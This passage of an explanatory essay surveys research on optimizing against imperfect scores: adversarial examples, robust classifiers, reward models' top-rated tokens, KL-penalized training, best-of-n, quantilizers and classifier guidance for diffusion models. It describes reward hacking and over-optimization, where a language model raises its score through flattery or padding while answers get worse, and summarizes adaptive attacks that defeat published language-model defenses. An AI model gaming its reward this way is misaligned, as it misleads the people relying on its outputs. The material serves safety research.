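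Patterns that look meaningless aren't always mistakes, though. Davis also describes work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a new classifier entirely on adversarial examples. In effect, they changed pictures of birds faintly so that another network classified them as bicycles, then labeled them as bicycles. They did the reverse with pictures of bicycles. The new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. The faint patterns must therefore be real evidence of the class in photographs, even though people don't notice them. A maximizer amplifies this evidence far beyond its strength in any photograph.

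### A frozen discriminator

One of the readers who took Soares to mean a GAN's discriminator predicted that its highest-scoring image would look at least as strange as DeepDream's pictures. They also predicted that if engineers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator would drift into nonhuman images. They said they hadn't tried the experiment.

Work on GAN training supports part of the second prediction. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), the paper that introduced GANs, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator can make the generator turn many different inputs into the same image. Luke Metz and colleagues explain why in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to always produce the image with the highest score. When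 they trained an ordinary GAN on points in eight clusters around a circle, its generator kept jumping from one cluster to another and never covered all eight at once.

This shows that a generator loses variety when the discriminator is frozen, but not what the single remaining face would look like, which probably depends on the search method. A generator that already makes faces can only move away from them gradually, whereas gradient ascent on the pixels can go straight to any pattern the discriminator has never classified. Normal training corrects the discriminator's mistakes soon after the generator exploits them.

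### The words that reward models rate highest

Unlike images, very short texts are few enough to check them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Depending on the model, there were about 128,000 or 256,000 possible answers, including scraps of computer code, emoji and blank space.

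Engineers train reward models on full answers, so most of these candidates were unlike anything in the training data, but the highest-scoring ones were still sensible. One model's top answers were forms of "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". Another ranked "freedom" first, "love" close behind, and ".life", which looks like code or a web address, sixth. The second model also ranked scraps of code near the bottom, so an unfamiliar input doesn't automatically get a high score.

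Both models made some errors at the bottom of the lists, where they gave very low scores to certain words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mostly in answers that human raters had rejected as harmful, so the models learned to give low scores to the words themselves.

Searching for longer answers gave stranger results. With a vocabulary of 256,000, there are about 10^108 possible strings of 20 tokens, too many to check, so the researchers used gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Starting from a row of x's, they searched for a high-scoring answer to a question about the best thing ever. The result praises "authentic Love" and goes on, "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" It scored 9.68, while the best single-word answer to a similar question had scored 4.56. The answer is warm and recognizably about love,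 but nobody would write it. It resembles a caricature of what human raters reward more than it resembles random noise.

A search can also go wrong when every candidate is an ordinary phrase. The same researchers took more than 7,000 things, people and ideas from a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher, and used the reward models to rank them as answers to which was the greatest ever. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics. The website's visitors ranked "Universe" first. The models' rankings correlated moderately with the visitors' ranking (0.29 on average), but moderate agreement over a whole list doesn't guarantee a reasonable item at the top.

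### Training on the worst nearby image

So far, the evidence mostly favors Soares. The best evidence against him comes from classifiers that engineers train to resist adversarial examples. The standard method is due to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on labeled photographs as small as possible. Madry and colleagues instead look for

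min over θ of the average, over photographs x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. δ is a change to the photograph, and ‖δ‖ is its size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The inner maximum is the largest loss that a change of size ε or less can cause, and the outer minimum is over the network's weights.

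In practice, the two parts alternate. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a limit of ε = 3 for ImageNet. For each photograph, the computer takes seven gradient steps that make the network's answer worse, and moves the image back to the limit whenever a step exceeds it. It then adjusts the weights to make the network give the altered photograph its original label. People call the trained network a robust classifier.

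A change of size 3 is small. Spread evenly over the image, it shifts each value by about two brightness steps out of 255. The largest possible difference between two images with these dimensions is 388, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) that two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

The earlier weighted sum shows why such a small limit matters. With 150,528 weights of 0.01, a change of size 3 can move the score by as much as 11.6, enough to overturn almost any answer. Robust training penalizes such sensitivity, so the network can no longer rely on thousands of faint contributions and has to use patterns that take a large change to create or remove, which tend to be visible to people.

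Madry and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits shows the effect. Davis writes that the attack on it had little success until the changes reached a size of about 4, by which point they no longer looked like noise. To turn a 9 into a 4 or a 7, for example, the attack erased part of the loop.

### Recognizable maxima

Santurkar and colleagues then used a robust classifier to generate images. They fixed the weights and followed the gradient of the class score for 60 steps, without any of the constraints used in feature visualization. The results were recognizable dogs, birds, insects and household objects, and the researchers showed randomly chosen examples.

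Each run of the search started from a blurry random pattern with the average colors and layout of the class, and had to stay within a distance of 40 from it. The starting pattern supplies some of the missing information about p(x), so this is not a free search over all images.

The distance limit doesn't seem to be essential, though. In another demonstration, Santurkar and colleagues started from photographs and let the search move up to 300 toward a different class, more than twice the typical distance between two photographs. The results still looked like the target animals, even though they had trained that classifier, which sorted animals into nine groups, with a limit of 3.5. Robust training mathematically guarantees nothing outside its small limit, but the improvement in these experiments extended well beyond it.

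However, the pictures weren't typical photographs. They scored 259 on the Inception Score, which uses a separate classifier to check whether images are varied and clearly belong to classes, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then one of the best image generators. But they did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that their Inception Score is inflated because their images are a kind of adversarial example, and adversarial examples often raise the confidence of other classifiers too.

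Even a robust classifier learns only what separates its classes. One of their classifiers, trained with a different measure of distance to tell horses from zebras, seems to have associated horses with blue sky. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the results were implausible.

Researchers disagree about why robust training has this effect. *MAGIC* (2022), which uses a mildly robust classifier to edit images, describes two views. One is that robust training makes the network learn higher-level features. The other is that it keeps the gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary. If the second view is right, robust training partly restores the missing log p(x), which makes the classifier more like a generative model.

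### When the changes also work on people

If a robust classifier's boundaries are close to human ones, changes that fool it should fool people too. Gaziv and colleagues tested this with 119 online participants, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then said which of nine kinds of animal it showed. The researchers used a robust network, again trained with a limit of 3, to alter the pictures by up to 30, or about 20 steps of brightness per value if spread evenly. Random changes of that size have no noticeable effect on people.

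After these changes, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular new animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in a photograph of the target animal. Participants needed about twice as much change as the robust networks did for the same effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

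One condition of the experiment comes close to what Soares described. When the search started from random noise, participants picked the intended animal 70% of the time, more often than when it started from a photograph. But Gaziv and colleagues say the pictures of some animals often weren't convincing. Participants had to pick one of nine animals and couldn't answer "none of these", so a vague resemblance to a crab might have been enough for them to pick "crab". An image that maximizes a robust classifier's score can evidently contain the right features without being a good picture.

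The results also show that human perception has weak points, some of which can be found even with ordinary networks. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two subtly altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. People chose the copy altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when neither copy looked anything like a cat.

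An experiment on monkeys came closer to a true maximum. In 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues recorded from single neurons in macaques' visual cortex while a program evolved images to make each neuron fire as strongly as possible. The final images made many neurons fire more strongly than any natural photograph in the comparison did, and they contained pieces of faces and bodies in odd, dreamlike combinations. The program drew its images with a generative network, which kept them from turning into static. The 2022 guess that an image tuned to a person's face-detecting circuits would look monstrous is therefore at least reasonable, though the experiment measured the responses of single neurons rather than a person's judgment.

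### Ironing out the squiggles

In 2018, Yudkowsky had a disagreement about exactly this with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop training from human feedback. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would always have what he called "weird squiggles". By this he meant special inputs that look like ordinary training examples but get the wrong answer. He doubted that anyone would have a competitive training method without them by the time people were trying to build human-level AI, at least if a powerful intelligence went looking for them. He didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would help. (He wished Goodfellow, by then a leading researcher on the problem, every success, and would have recommended giving him a billion dollars if he could use it.)

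Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and so more data, to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis thinks the results of Gaziv and colleagues somewhat support Christiano's view. If the smallest changes that fool a network also fool people, the network has learned roughly the right boundary, and the squiggles look like a technical problem that better methods can reduce. He grants that it may be too early to say. He also doesn't think this makes AI safe, because an enormous search could still find inputs that a network misclassifies.

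But one commenter on the essay suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. The method assumes that every image within a small distance of a labeled photograph has the same label, and that assumption has no obvious counterpart for judging a plan or a possible future. Engineers could ask people to judge the strange cases directly, but that would be slow and expensive, and human judgment may have adversarial examples too.

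The last point weakens Davis's evidence more than it may seem. A picture of a face succeeds if it looks right to everyone, but a plan meant to make people well off can look right to them and still fail. A robust model of human approval would have whatever weak points human approval has.

Recognizable gradients don't prove that a classifier is robust. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan described a classifier that combines several resolutions of an image. Attacks on it produced changes that resembled the target class. Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that stronger attacks defeated most of the classifier's apparent robustness.

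Progress on the standard robustness tests has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes that ordinary classifiers label almost perfectly. Their best robust network got 74% right under attack, three points above the previous record. They projected that more data and computing power would slowly raise this toward a ceiling of about 90%. After showing people some of the images that had fooled the network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture showed. These results fit Christiano's view that capacity and data are the obstacle. They also fit Yudkowsky's doubt that a robust method would be competitive, since reaching the ceiling is projected to take an impractical amount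 of computing power.

The results outside image recognition seem more favorable to Yudkowsky's view. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged, even though amateurs could easily beat the attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, including adversarial training. The defenses stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

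*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that letting a language model reason for longer made many attacks fail, even without adversarial training, though some still worked. Later in 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tested 12 published defenses for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks Nasr and colleagues designed for each specific defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

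## Distributions between sampling and maximizing

The attacks that beat these defenses depend on a search that keeps whatever works best, however unusual it is. Engineers who want better outputs from a generative model usually optimize much less aggressively, and only shift the model's distribution, p(x), toward items with a higher score, s(x). They can do this in several ways, some much better than others at excluding a rare item that the score badly overrates.

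### Charging for distance

One common method charges a price for moving away from the base distribution p. The usual measure of how far a new distribution q has moved is the KL divergence,

KL(q‖p) = average, over items x drawn from q, of log( q(x) / p(x) ).

The KL divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If q keeps a tenth of what p produces, each remaining item is ten times as likely as before, and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. If q always returns one item that p returns once in a billion draws, the divergence is the logarithm of a billion, or about 20.7.

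Engineers then look for the q with the highest value of

average of s(x) under q − β KL(q‖p).

The best q has a simple form. Let Z be the average of exp(s(x)/β) under p, and let

p*(x) = p(x) exp(s(x)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives s(x) = β log p*(x) − β log p(x) + β log Z. If you substitute this for s(x) in the quantity above, the log p(x) terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β KL(q‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when q equals p*. So the tilted distribution p* is the best q.

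When β is very large, s(x)/β is close to zero for every item, so the exponential is close to 1 and drawing from p* is nearly the same as plain sampling from p. As β approaches zero, any item with a higher score becomes overwhelmingly more likely than any item with a lower one, and all the probability moves to the highest-scoring item that p can produce. A diffusion model gives every possible image some density, so in its case that item is the argmax of s(x) over all images.

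Developers of language models often use this objective in reinforcement learning, where they repeatedly sample answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the KL term, such training pushes the model toward a degenerate distribution. It compares training with the term to updating a belief, where the base distribution is the starting belief and exp(s(x)/β) is the weight of the evidence for each item.

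### A pattern that appears once in a billion

Suppose an image generator makes only three kinds of picture. Ordinary portraits have probability 0.9 and a reward model score of 3, and striking portraits have probability 0.1 and a score of 5. A meaningless pattern has a probability of one in a billion but a score of 30. The tilted distribution then depends on β as follows.

| β | Ordinary | Striking | Pattern | Average score | KL divergence |
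|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 90% | 10% | 0.0000001% | 3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.06% | 3.5 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 66.9% | 28.2% | 4.9% | 4.9 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 29.9 | 20.6 |

At β = 2 the tilt seems to work well. Striking portraits are more than twice as common as before, and an engineer who looked at 100 pictures would have only about a 6% chance of seeing the pattern. At β = 1 the generator makes almost nothing but the pattern.

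The change is abrupt because β divides the score inside an exponential. For any two items a and b,

log( p*(a) / p*(b) ) = log( p(a) / p(b) ) + ( s(a) − s(b) ) / β.

For the pattern and the ordinary portraits, the first term is −20.6 and the second is 27/β. Lowering β from 2 to 1.5 multiplies the odds of the pattern relative to ordinary portraits by 90, and lowering it from 1.5 to 1 multiplies them by another 8,100. The pattern and ordinary portraits are equally common at β = 1.31, where the two terms cancel.

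By the same formula, striking portraits would outnumber ordinary ones only below β = 0.91, where most of the pictures already show the pattern. Striking portraits never make up much more than 28% of the output, so no value of β makes them the majority. The average score gives no warning of this, because it keeps rising as β falls and rises fastest when the pictures stop being portraits.

One fix is to cap the score. If the cap were 5, the pattern would tie with the striking portraits, and its share would stay below one in 100 million however small β became. But the engineer would have to know that the best real pictures score about 5.

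### Collapse without a bad item

A tilt can concentrate on very few outputs even when all of the candidates are good. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue this from the formula for two items in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model and their scores differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the tilted distribution makes the higher-scoring answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. The other answer would in practice never appear, even though a person might not care which one they got.

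Giving all good answers the same score doesn't restore variety. The second term is then zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model for every β. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the base model, it is also 15 times as likely under the ideal trained model.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They repeated ordinary training across a range of β values, and all but one of the resulting models gave only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With equal rewards, their formula predicts that perfect training would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process itself probably removed some of the variety.

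*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that goal and needing careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every item the base model can produce keeps some probability. The two papers disagree mostly about the meaning of "collapse", since an item with a probability of 10^−43 is still possible but will never be seen in practice. The penalty's weight, β, is also hard to choose for image models. In a small demonstration in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a large β kept the reward from rising and a small one caused severe collapse.

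Both papers that attribute the problem to the objective offer a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the scores of all items above a chosen threshold so that they become equally likely, however rare they were in the base model. In the task with 1s and 2s, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended questions, the adjusted training also scored higher than standard methods on a second reward model not used in training, so the variety didn't reduce quality there.

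But these remedies rely on the score more than an ordinary tilt does. If each kind of picture in the three-picture example is treated as a single item and the threshold is 5, the adjustment at β = 2 would raise the pattern's share from 0.06% to about 19%. Only its rarity in the base distribution kept the pattern out, and the adjustment removes the penalty for being rare. The 2026 paper's method, used without a KL penalty, makes outcomes appear in proportion to their reward, which would give the pattern 30/38 of the output, or 79%.

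### Conditioning on "face"

Sampling from a class turns out to be a special case of the tilt. Use the logarithm of a classifier's output, log P(y|x), as the score and set β to 1. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, and the tilted distribution is

p(x) P(y|x) / p(y),

where p(y) is how common the class is under the base distribution. By Bayes' rule, this is p(x|y), the distribution of items in the class. Statisticians call this conditioning on y, and it is what some of Soares's critics had in mind when they talked about drawing from the good essays.

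A classifier's output can't exceed 1, so conditioning on a label y can multiply an item's probability by at most 1/p(y). If 1% of a generator's images are faces, the limit for the label "face" is 100. Suppose the classifier rates a photograph of a face at 90% and a pattern, which the generator produces once in a billion draws, at 99.99%. Conditioning multiplies the photograph's probability by 90 and the pattern's by 99.99, so the pattern still appears only about once in 10 million draws. A search for the highest face score would choose the pattern over the photograph.

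The classifier therefore doesn't need to be right about every possible image. It needs to make few mistakes on the images that the generator actually produces, which is what ordinary training and testing check. Grace's faces are an even easier case, because a generator trained only on faces needs no classifier. (Classifier guidance for diffusion models pushes harder than conditioning does when engineers raise its guidance scale, so this limit no longer applies to it.)

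Conditioning becomes unreliable when the class is rare. Suppose the classifier accepts every face and also wrongly accepts one in 1,000 other images. About 9% of the accepted images are mistakes if 1% of the generator's images are faces, but 99.9% are mistakes if only one in a million are faces.

### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling draws n items from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. An item can be returned only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the base model. The same limit applies to any rule that chooses among n draws, including soft best-of-n, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as choosing one at random with a preference for higher scores.

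For the three pictures, best-of-n does far better than any tilt. With n = 100, it returns a striking portrait 99.997% of the time and the pattern about once in 10 million runs. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it would return the pattern just as often if the pattern scored 6 instead of 30.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't give similar protection. Best-of-100 makes no item more than 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base is at most log 100, or 4.6. But another distribution with the same divergence could return the pattern a quarter of the time. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the factors by which probabilities change, so a very large increase in one rare item's probability raises it much less.

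Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with an explicit limit, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her formal paper, which appeared in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The base distribution might be the actions a person would be likely to take. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI system is tasked with curing cancer, and reducing cancer by causing some other deadly disease scores highly under an imperfect goal. A quantilizer based on human actions would rarely do this, because a person almost never would.

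Taylor's guarantee follows from the limit. Suppose actions can do harm that the score doesn't measure, and that this harm is never negative. The average harm from a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% is at most 10 times the base distribution's, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. If a person causes a disaster in one of every million decisions, the top-10% quantilizer does so in at most one of every 100,000. No other method that keeps to the same limit achieves a higher average score.

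The guarantee covers only a single choice, though, and the limits multiply when a system makes many. Nine independent choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to a billion times as likely, so a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution could become common. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers do badly, along with cases where the base distribution's ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

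### When the good items are rare too

A limit on how much more likely rare items can become applies equally to brilliant items and broken ones. Suppose one in a million of a language model's essays is brilliant. Best-of-1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, even if the scoring is perfect. A million draws raise that chance to 63%, but they can also make an even rarer, worthless essay up to a million times as likely.

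Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that in some cases any method of drawing and scoring samples needs roughly M draws to match an ideal distribution that makes items M times as likely as they are under the base model. This holds even with a perfect score. Engineers can avoid needing so many draws by improving the base model so that good items are no longer rare in it.

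In 2022, one of Soares's defenders predicted that if engineers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces and then used a classifier to push it toward faces, good faces would be very difficult or impossible to get. This seems reasonable, because the classifier would have to supply nearly everything the base model normally contributes. It also suggests that Grace's example depends on how common the desired outputs already are in the base distribution. Faces are very common in photographs, but really good plans may be uncommon among the plans people make.

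### Errors with heavy tails

How badly a KL penalty fails depends on how often the score makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the true value plus an error. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

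exp(at) × P(error > t) → ∞ as t grows, for every a > 0.

Under these conditions a model can reach any average score while its KL divergence from the base stays as close to zero as you like. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Then an error above a million occurs once in 10^18 draws. If training makes such outputs appear once in 100,000 draws instead, the average score rises by about 10 or more, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 outputs are the same as before, so the true value has hardly changed. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in this case, because Z is infinite for every β.

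With a light-tailed error, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), making errors above a million appear once in 100,000 draws requires a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the average true value rise without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

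They get similar results for a method that returns a random item whose score exceeds a threshold, which is close to what a quantilizer does. If the score's error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the returned items becomes no better than the base model's as the threshold rises, because nearly every item above a very high threshold is there due to its error. A quantilizer with a very small q could therefore keep Taylor's guarantee and still gain nothing from the score.

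Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for errors like this and found mostly light tails. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 passages from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, and the chat model was so unlikely to write it that the KL divergence would have been 13. But they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and they warn that later sources of reward may have heavier tails. Bounding the score would prevent the problem but can cause others. A trading program with a bounded reward, for instance, is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

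### Past the peak

Light tails alone don't make a learned score safe to optimize. Over-optimization means raising the score past the point where the quality it stands for starts to decline. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized a language model to score higher on a small reward model, its score on the large one rose at first and then fell.

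This is hard to reconcile with the theorem about light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors aren't independent of true value. The features that lead a reward model to overrate an answer, such as flattery or padding, may also make the answer worse. In that case, beyond some point, a higher score would suggest a worse answer, even if no single error were enormous.

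*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines reward hacking by a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the score and the KL divergence keep rising. An engineer who watches only those two numbers can't tell when the model has passed the threshold.

Best-of-n has such a threshold too. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied it to grade-school math problems with several language models and an imperfect reward model. Accuracy improved as n grew and later declined. They also prove a bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison distribution. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

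C/n + √n × ε.

C is large when the base model rarely produces the comparison's answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's own samples. The first term falls as n grows, because the draws are more likely to include good answers. The second term rises, because the draws are also more likely to include rare answers that the reward model overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.03 at n = 10, 0.20 at n = 100, 0.33 at n = 1,000 and 1.0 at n = 10,000. The best n depends on C and ε, which engineers usually don't know, and it can differ between questions.

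Huang and colleagues propose a method that makes an item's weight grow in proportion to its score above a cutoff, instead of exponentially, and gives no weight to items below the cutoff. For the three pictures, with their version of β set to 0.1, the cutoff is 4. Ordinary portraits no longer appear, striking portraits make up nearly all of the output, and the pattern appears about once in 4 million draws. They prove that the method achieves the best possible guarantee for average true reward, up to a constant factor, and that the guarantee doesn't get worse with more draws. They note that a KL penalty can miss that guarantee at every setting of β.

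Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to one from the base model. They argue that this is closer to how developers train and test reward models, since people usually compare answers rather than give each one a true numerical value. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method of drawing and scoring samples, to within a logarithmic factor. It still gets worse when n is too large, so they offer a variant that draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M. This is essentially a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Extra draws make it more accurate without raising the limit of M, so it doesn't get worse as N grows, although someone still has to choose M.

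The difference between win rate and average true reward matters for safety. Win rate counts a disastrous answer as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull answer. If one answer in 1,000 is a disaster, the win rate falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however bad the disaster is. Average true reward includes the size of the loss, but only if the reward scale goes low enough to represent it.

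## Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

In the three-picture example, the model can be tilted by listing every possible image and reweighting it, but a diffusion model can produce far too many images to list. Best-of-n works, but it wastes most of its draws when the desired images are rare. Classifier guidance instead changes the denoising steps to move each image toward a chosen class as it forms.

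### One extra term in each step

At each step, an unguided sampler uses the gradient of log p(x), where x is the current noisy image and p is the density of images at that noise level. To draw from a class y, it needs the gradient of log p(x|y) instead. In Bayes' rule, the log p(y) term is the same for every image, so its gradient is zero, which leaves

gradient of log p(x|y) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(y|x).

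The diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier supplies the second. Engineers can train the classifier separately, even after the diffusion model is finished. However, they have to train it on noisy photographs, because the image is mostly noise for much of the process. Given a noisy image, the classifier estimates the chance that the clean image underneath belongs to the class.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, multiplied the classifier's gradient by a number, the guidance scale w:

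gradient of log p(x) + w × gradient of log p(y|x).

Since w log p(y|x) is the logarithm of p(y|x)^w, guidance with scale w targets a distribution proportional to p(x) p(y|x)^w. This is the tilted distribution with log p(y|x) as the score and β = 1/w. Setting w to 0 gives plain sampling, and setting it to 1 gives conditioning on the class. As w grows without limit, the distribution concentrates on the images with the highest class probability.

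### Scale 1 and scale 10

Dhariwal and Nichol first tried this on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images didn't look like members of it. When they asked for Pembroke Welsh corgis, for example, they got few convincing ones. At a scale of 10, the classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100% and the images mostly did show corgis. Raising the scale had improved the images, the opposite of what happens when gradient ascent on pixels pushes the classifier's score higher.

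They also measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real photographs, and recall, the share of real photographs that resemble something the model generates. They used a separate network to measure the resemblance. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) depends on both qualities, and lower is better.

| Diffusion model | Classifier scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
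| Trained without labels | none | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

A model trained with labels already samples from p(x|y), so adding a classifier at scale 1 changes the target distribution to one proportional to p(x) p(y|x)². For these models, precision rose up to scale 10 while recall fell by half. FID was best at a lower scale, above which the loss of variety outweighed the gain in realism.

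The FID in the second row of the table should have stayed near 26, because conditioning on every class in its usual proportion and pooling the results should give back the base distribution. It got worse, so guidance at scale 1 was not achieving true conditioning.

Poleski, Tabor and Spurek (2024), in *GeoGuide*, found that part of the reason is that the classifier's push shrinks almost to nothing as sampling goes on. Switching it off after the first 30% of the steps made little difference. The push shrinks because each step multiplies the gradient by the variance of that step's noise, which falls over time. Also, in a classifier with two classes, the gradient of log P is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by 1 − P, so at a probability of 99% only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient is left. Poleski and colleagues gave the push the same length at every step, which lowered the FID of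 the model trained without labels from 12.0 to 7.3 and left precision and recall about the same. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) instead gives less weight to predictions in which the classifier is overconfident.

### Why a tenfold scale did not produce static

Dhariwal and Nichol remark that they could raise the scale by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial examples. This needs explaining, because gradient ascent easily finds static that a classifier labels with 99.99% confidence.

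Much of the explanation is that a probability can't exceed 1. Guidance weights each image by p(y|x)^w, which comes out as follows.

| Classifier's probability | Weight at w = 1 | Weight at w = 10 | Weight at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 10^−30 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

At a scale of 10, a good photograph with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.6, so an image with a perfect score is favored over it by only 1.7 to 1. The photograph is favored over an image with a probability of 0.5 by about 600 to 1. Moderate guidance therefore mostly removes images to which the classifier assigns low probabilities, and does little to favor those with the highest.

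Suppose 1% of a generator's images are faces, which the classifier gives a face probability of 0.95, and one in a billion is a meaningless pattern, which it gives 0.9999. If all the other images have a face probability near zero, the pattern makes up about one in 6 million of the guided images at a guidance scale of 10, one in 60,000 at a scale of 100, and about a third at 300. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the pattern stays rare after a tenfold increase in the scale, but not if the scale keeps increasing. A reward model whose scores have no upper limit lacks even this limited protection.

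An experiment and a proof fit this account. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) finds that guidance works by pushing samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, where its predictions are uncertain. *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) proves that guidance lowers the average of 1/P, where P is the classifier's probability for the intended class. Because 1/P is 100 when P is 0.01 but only about 1 when P is 0.99, the average depends mostly on how many low-P images remain.

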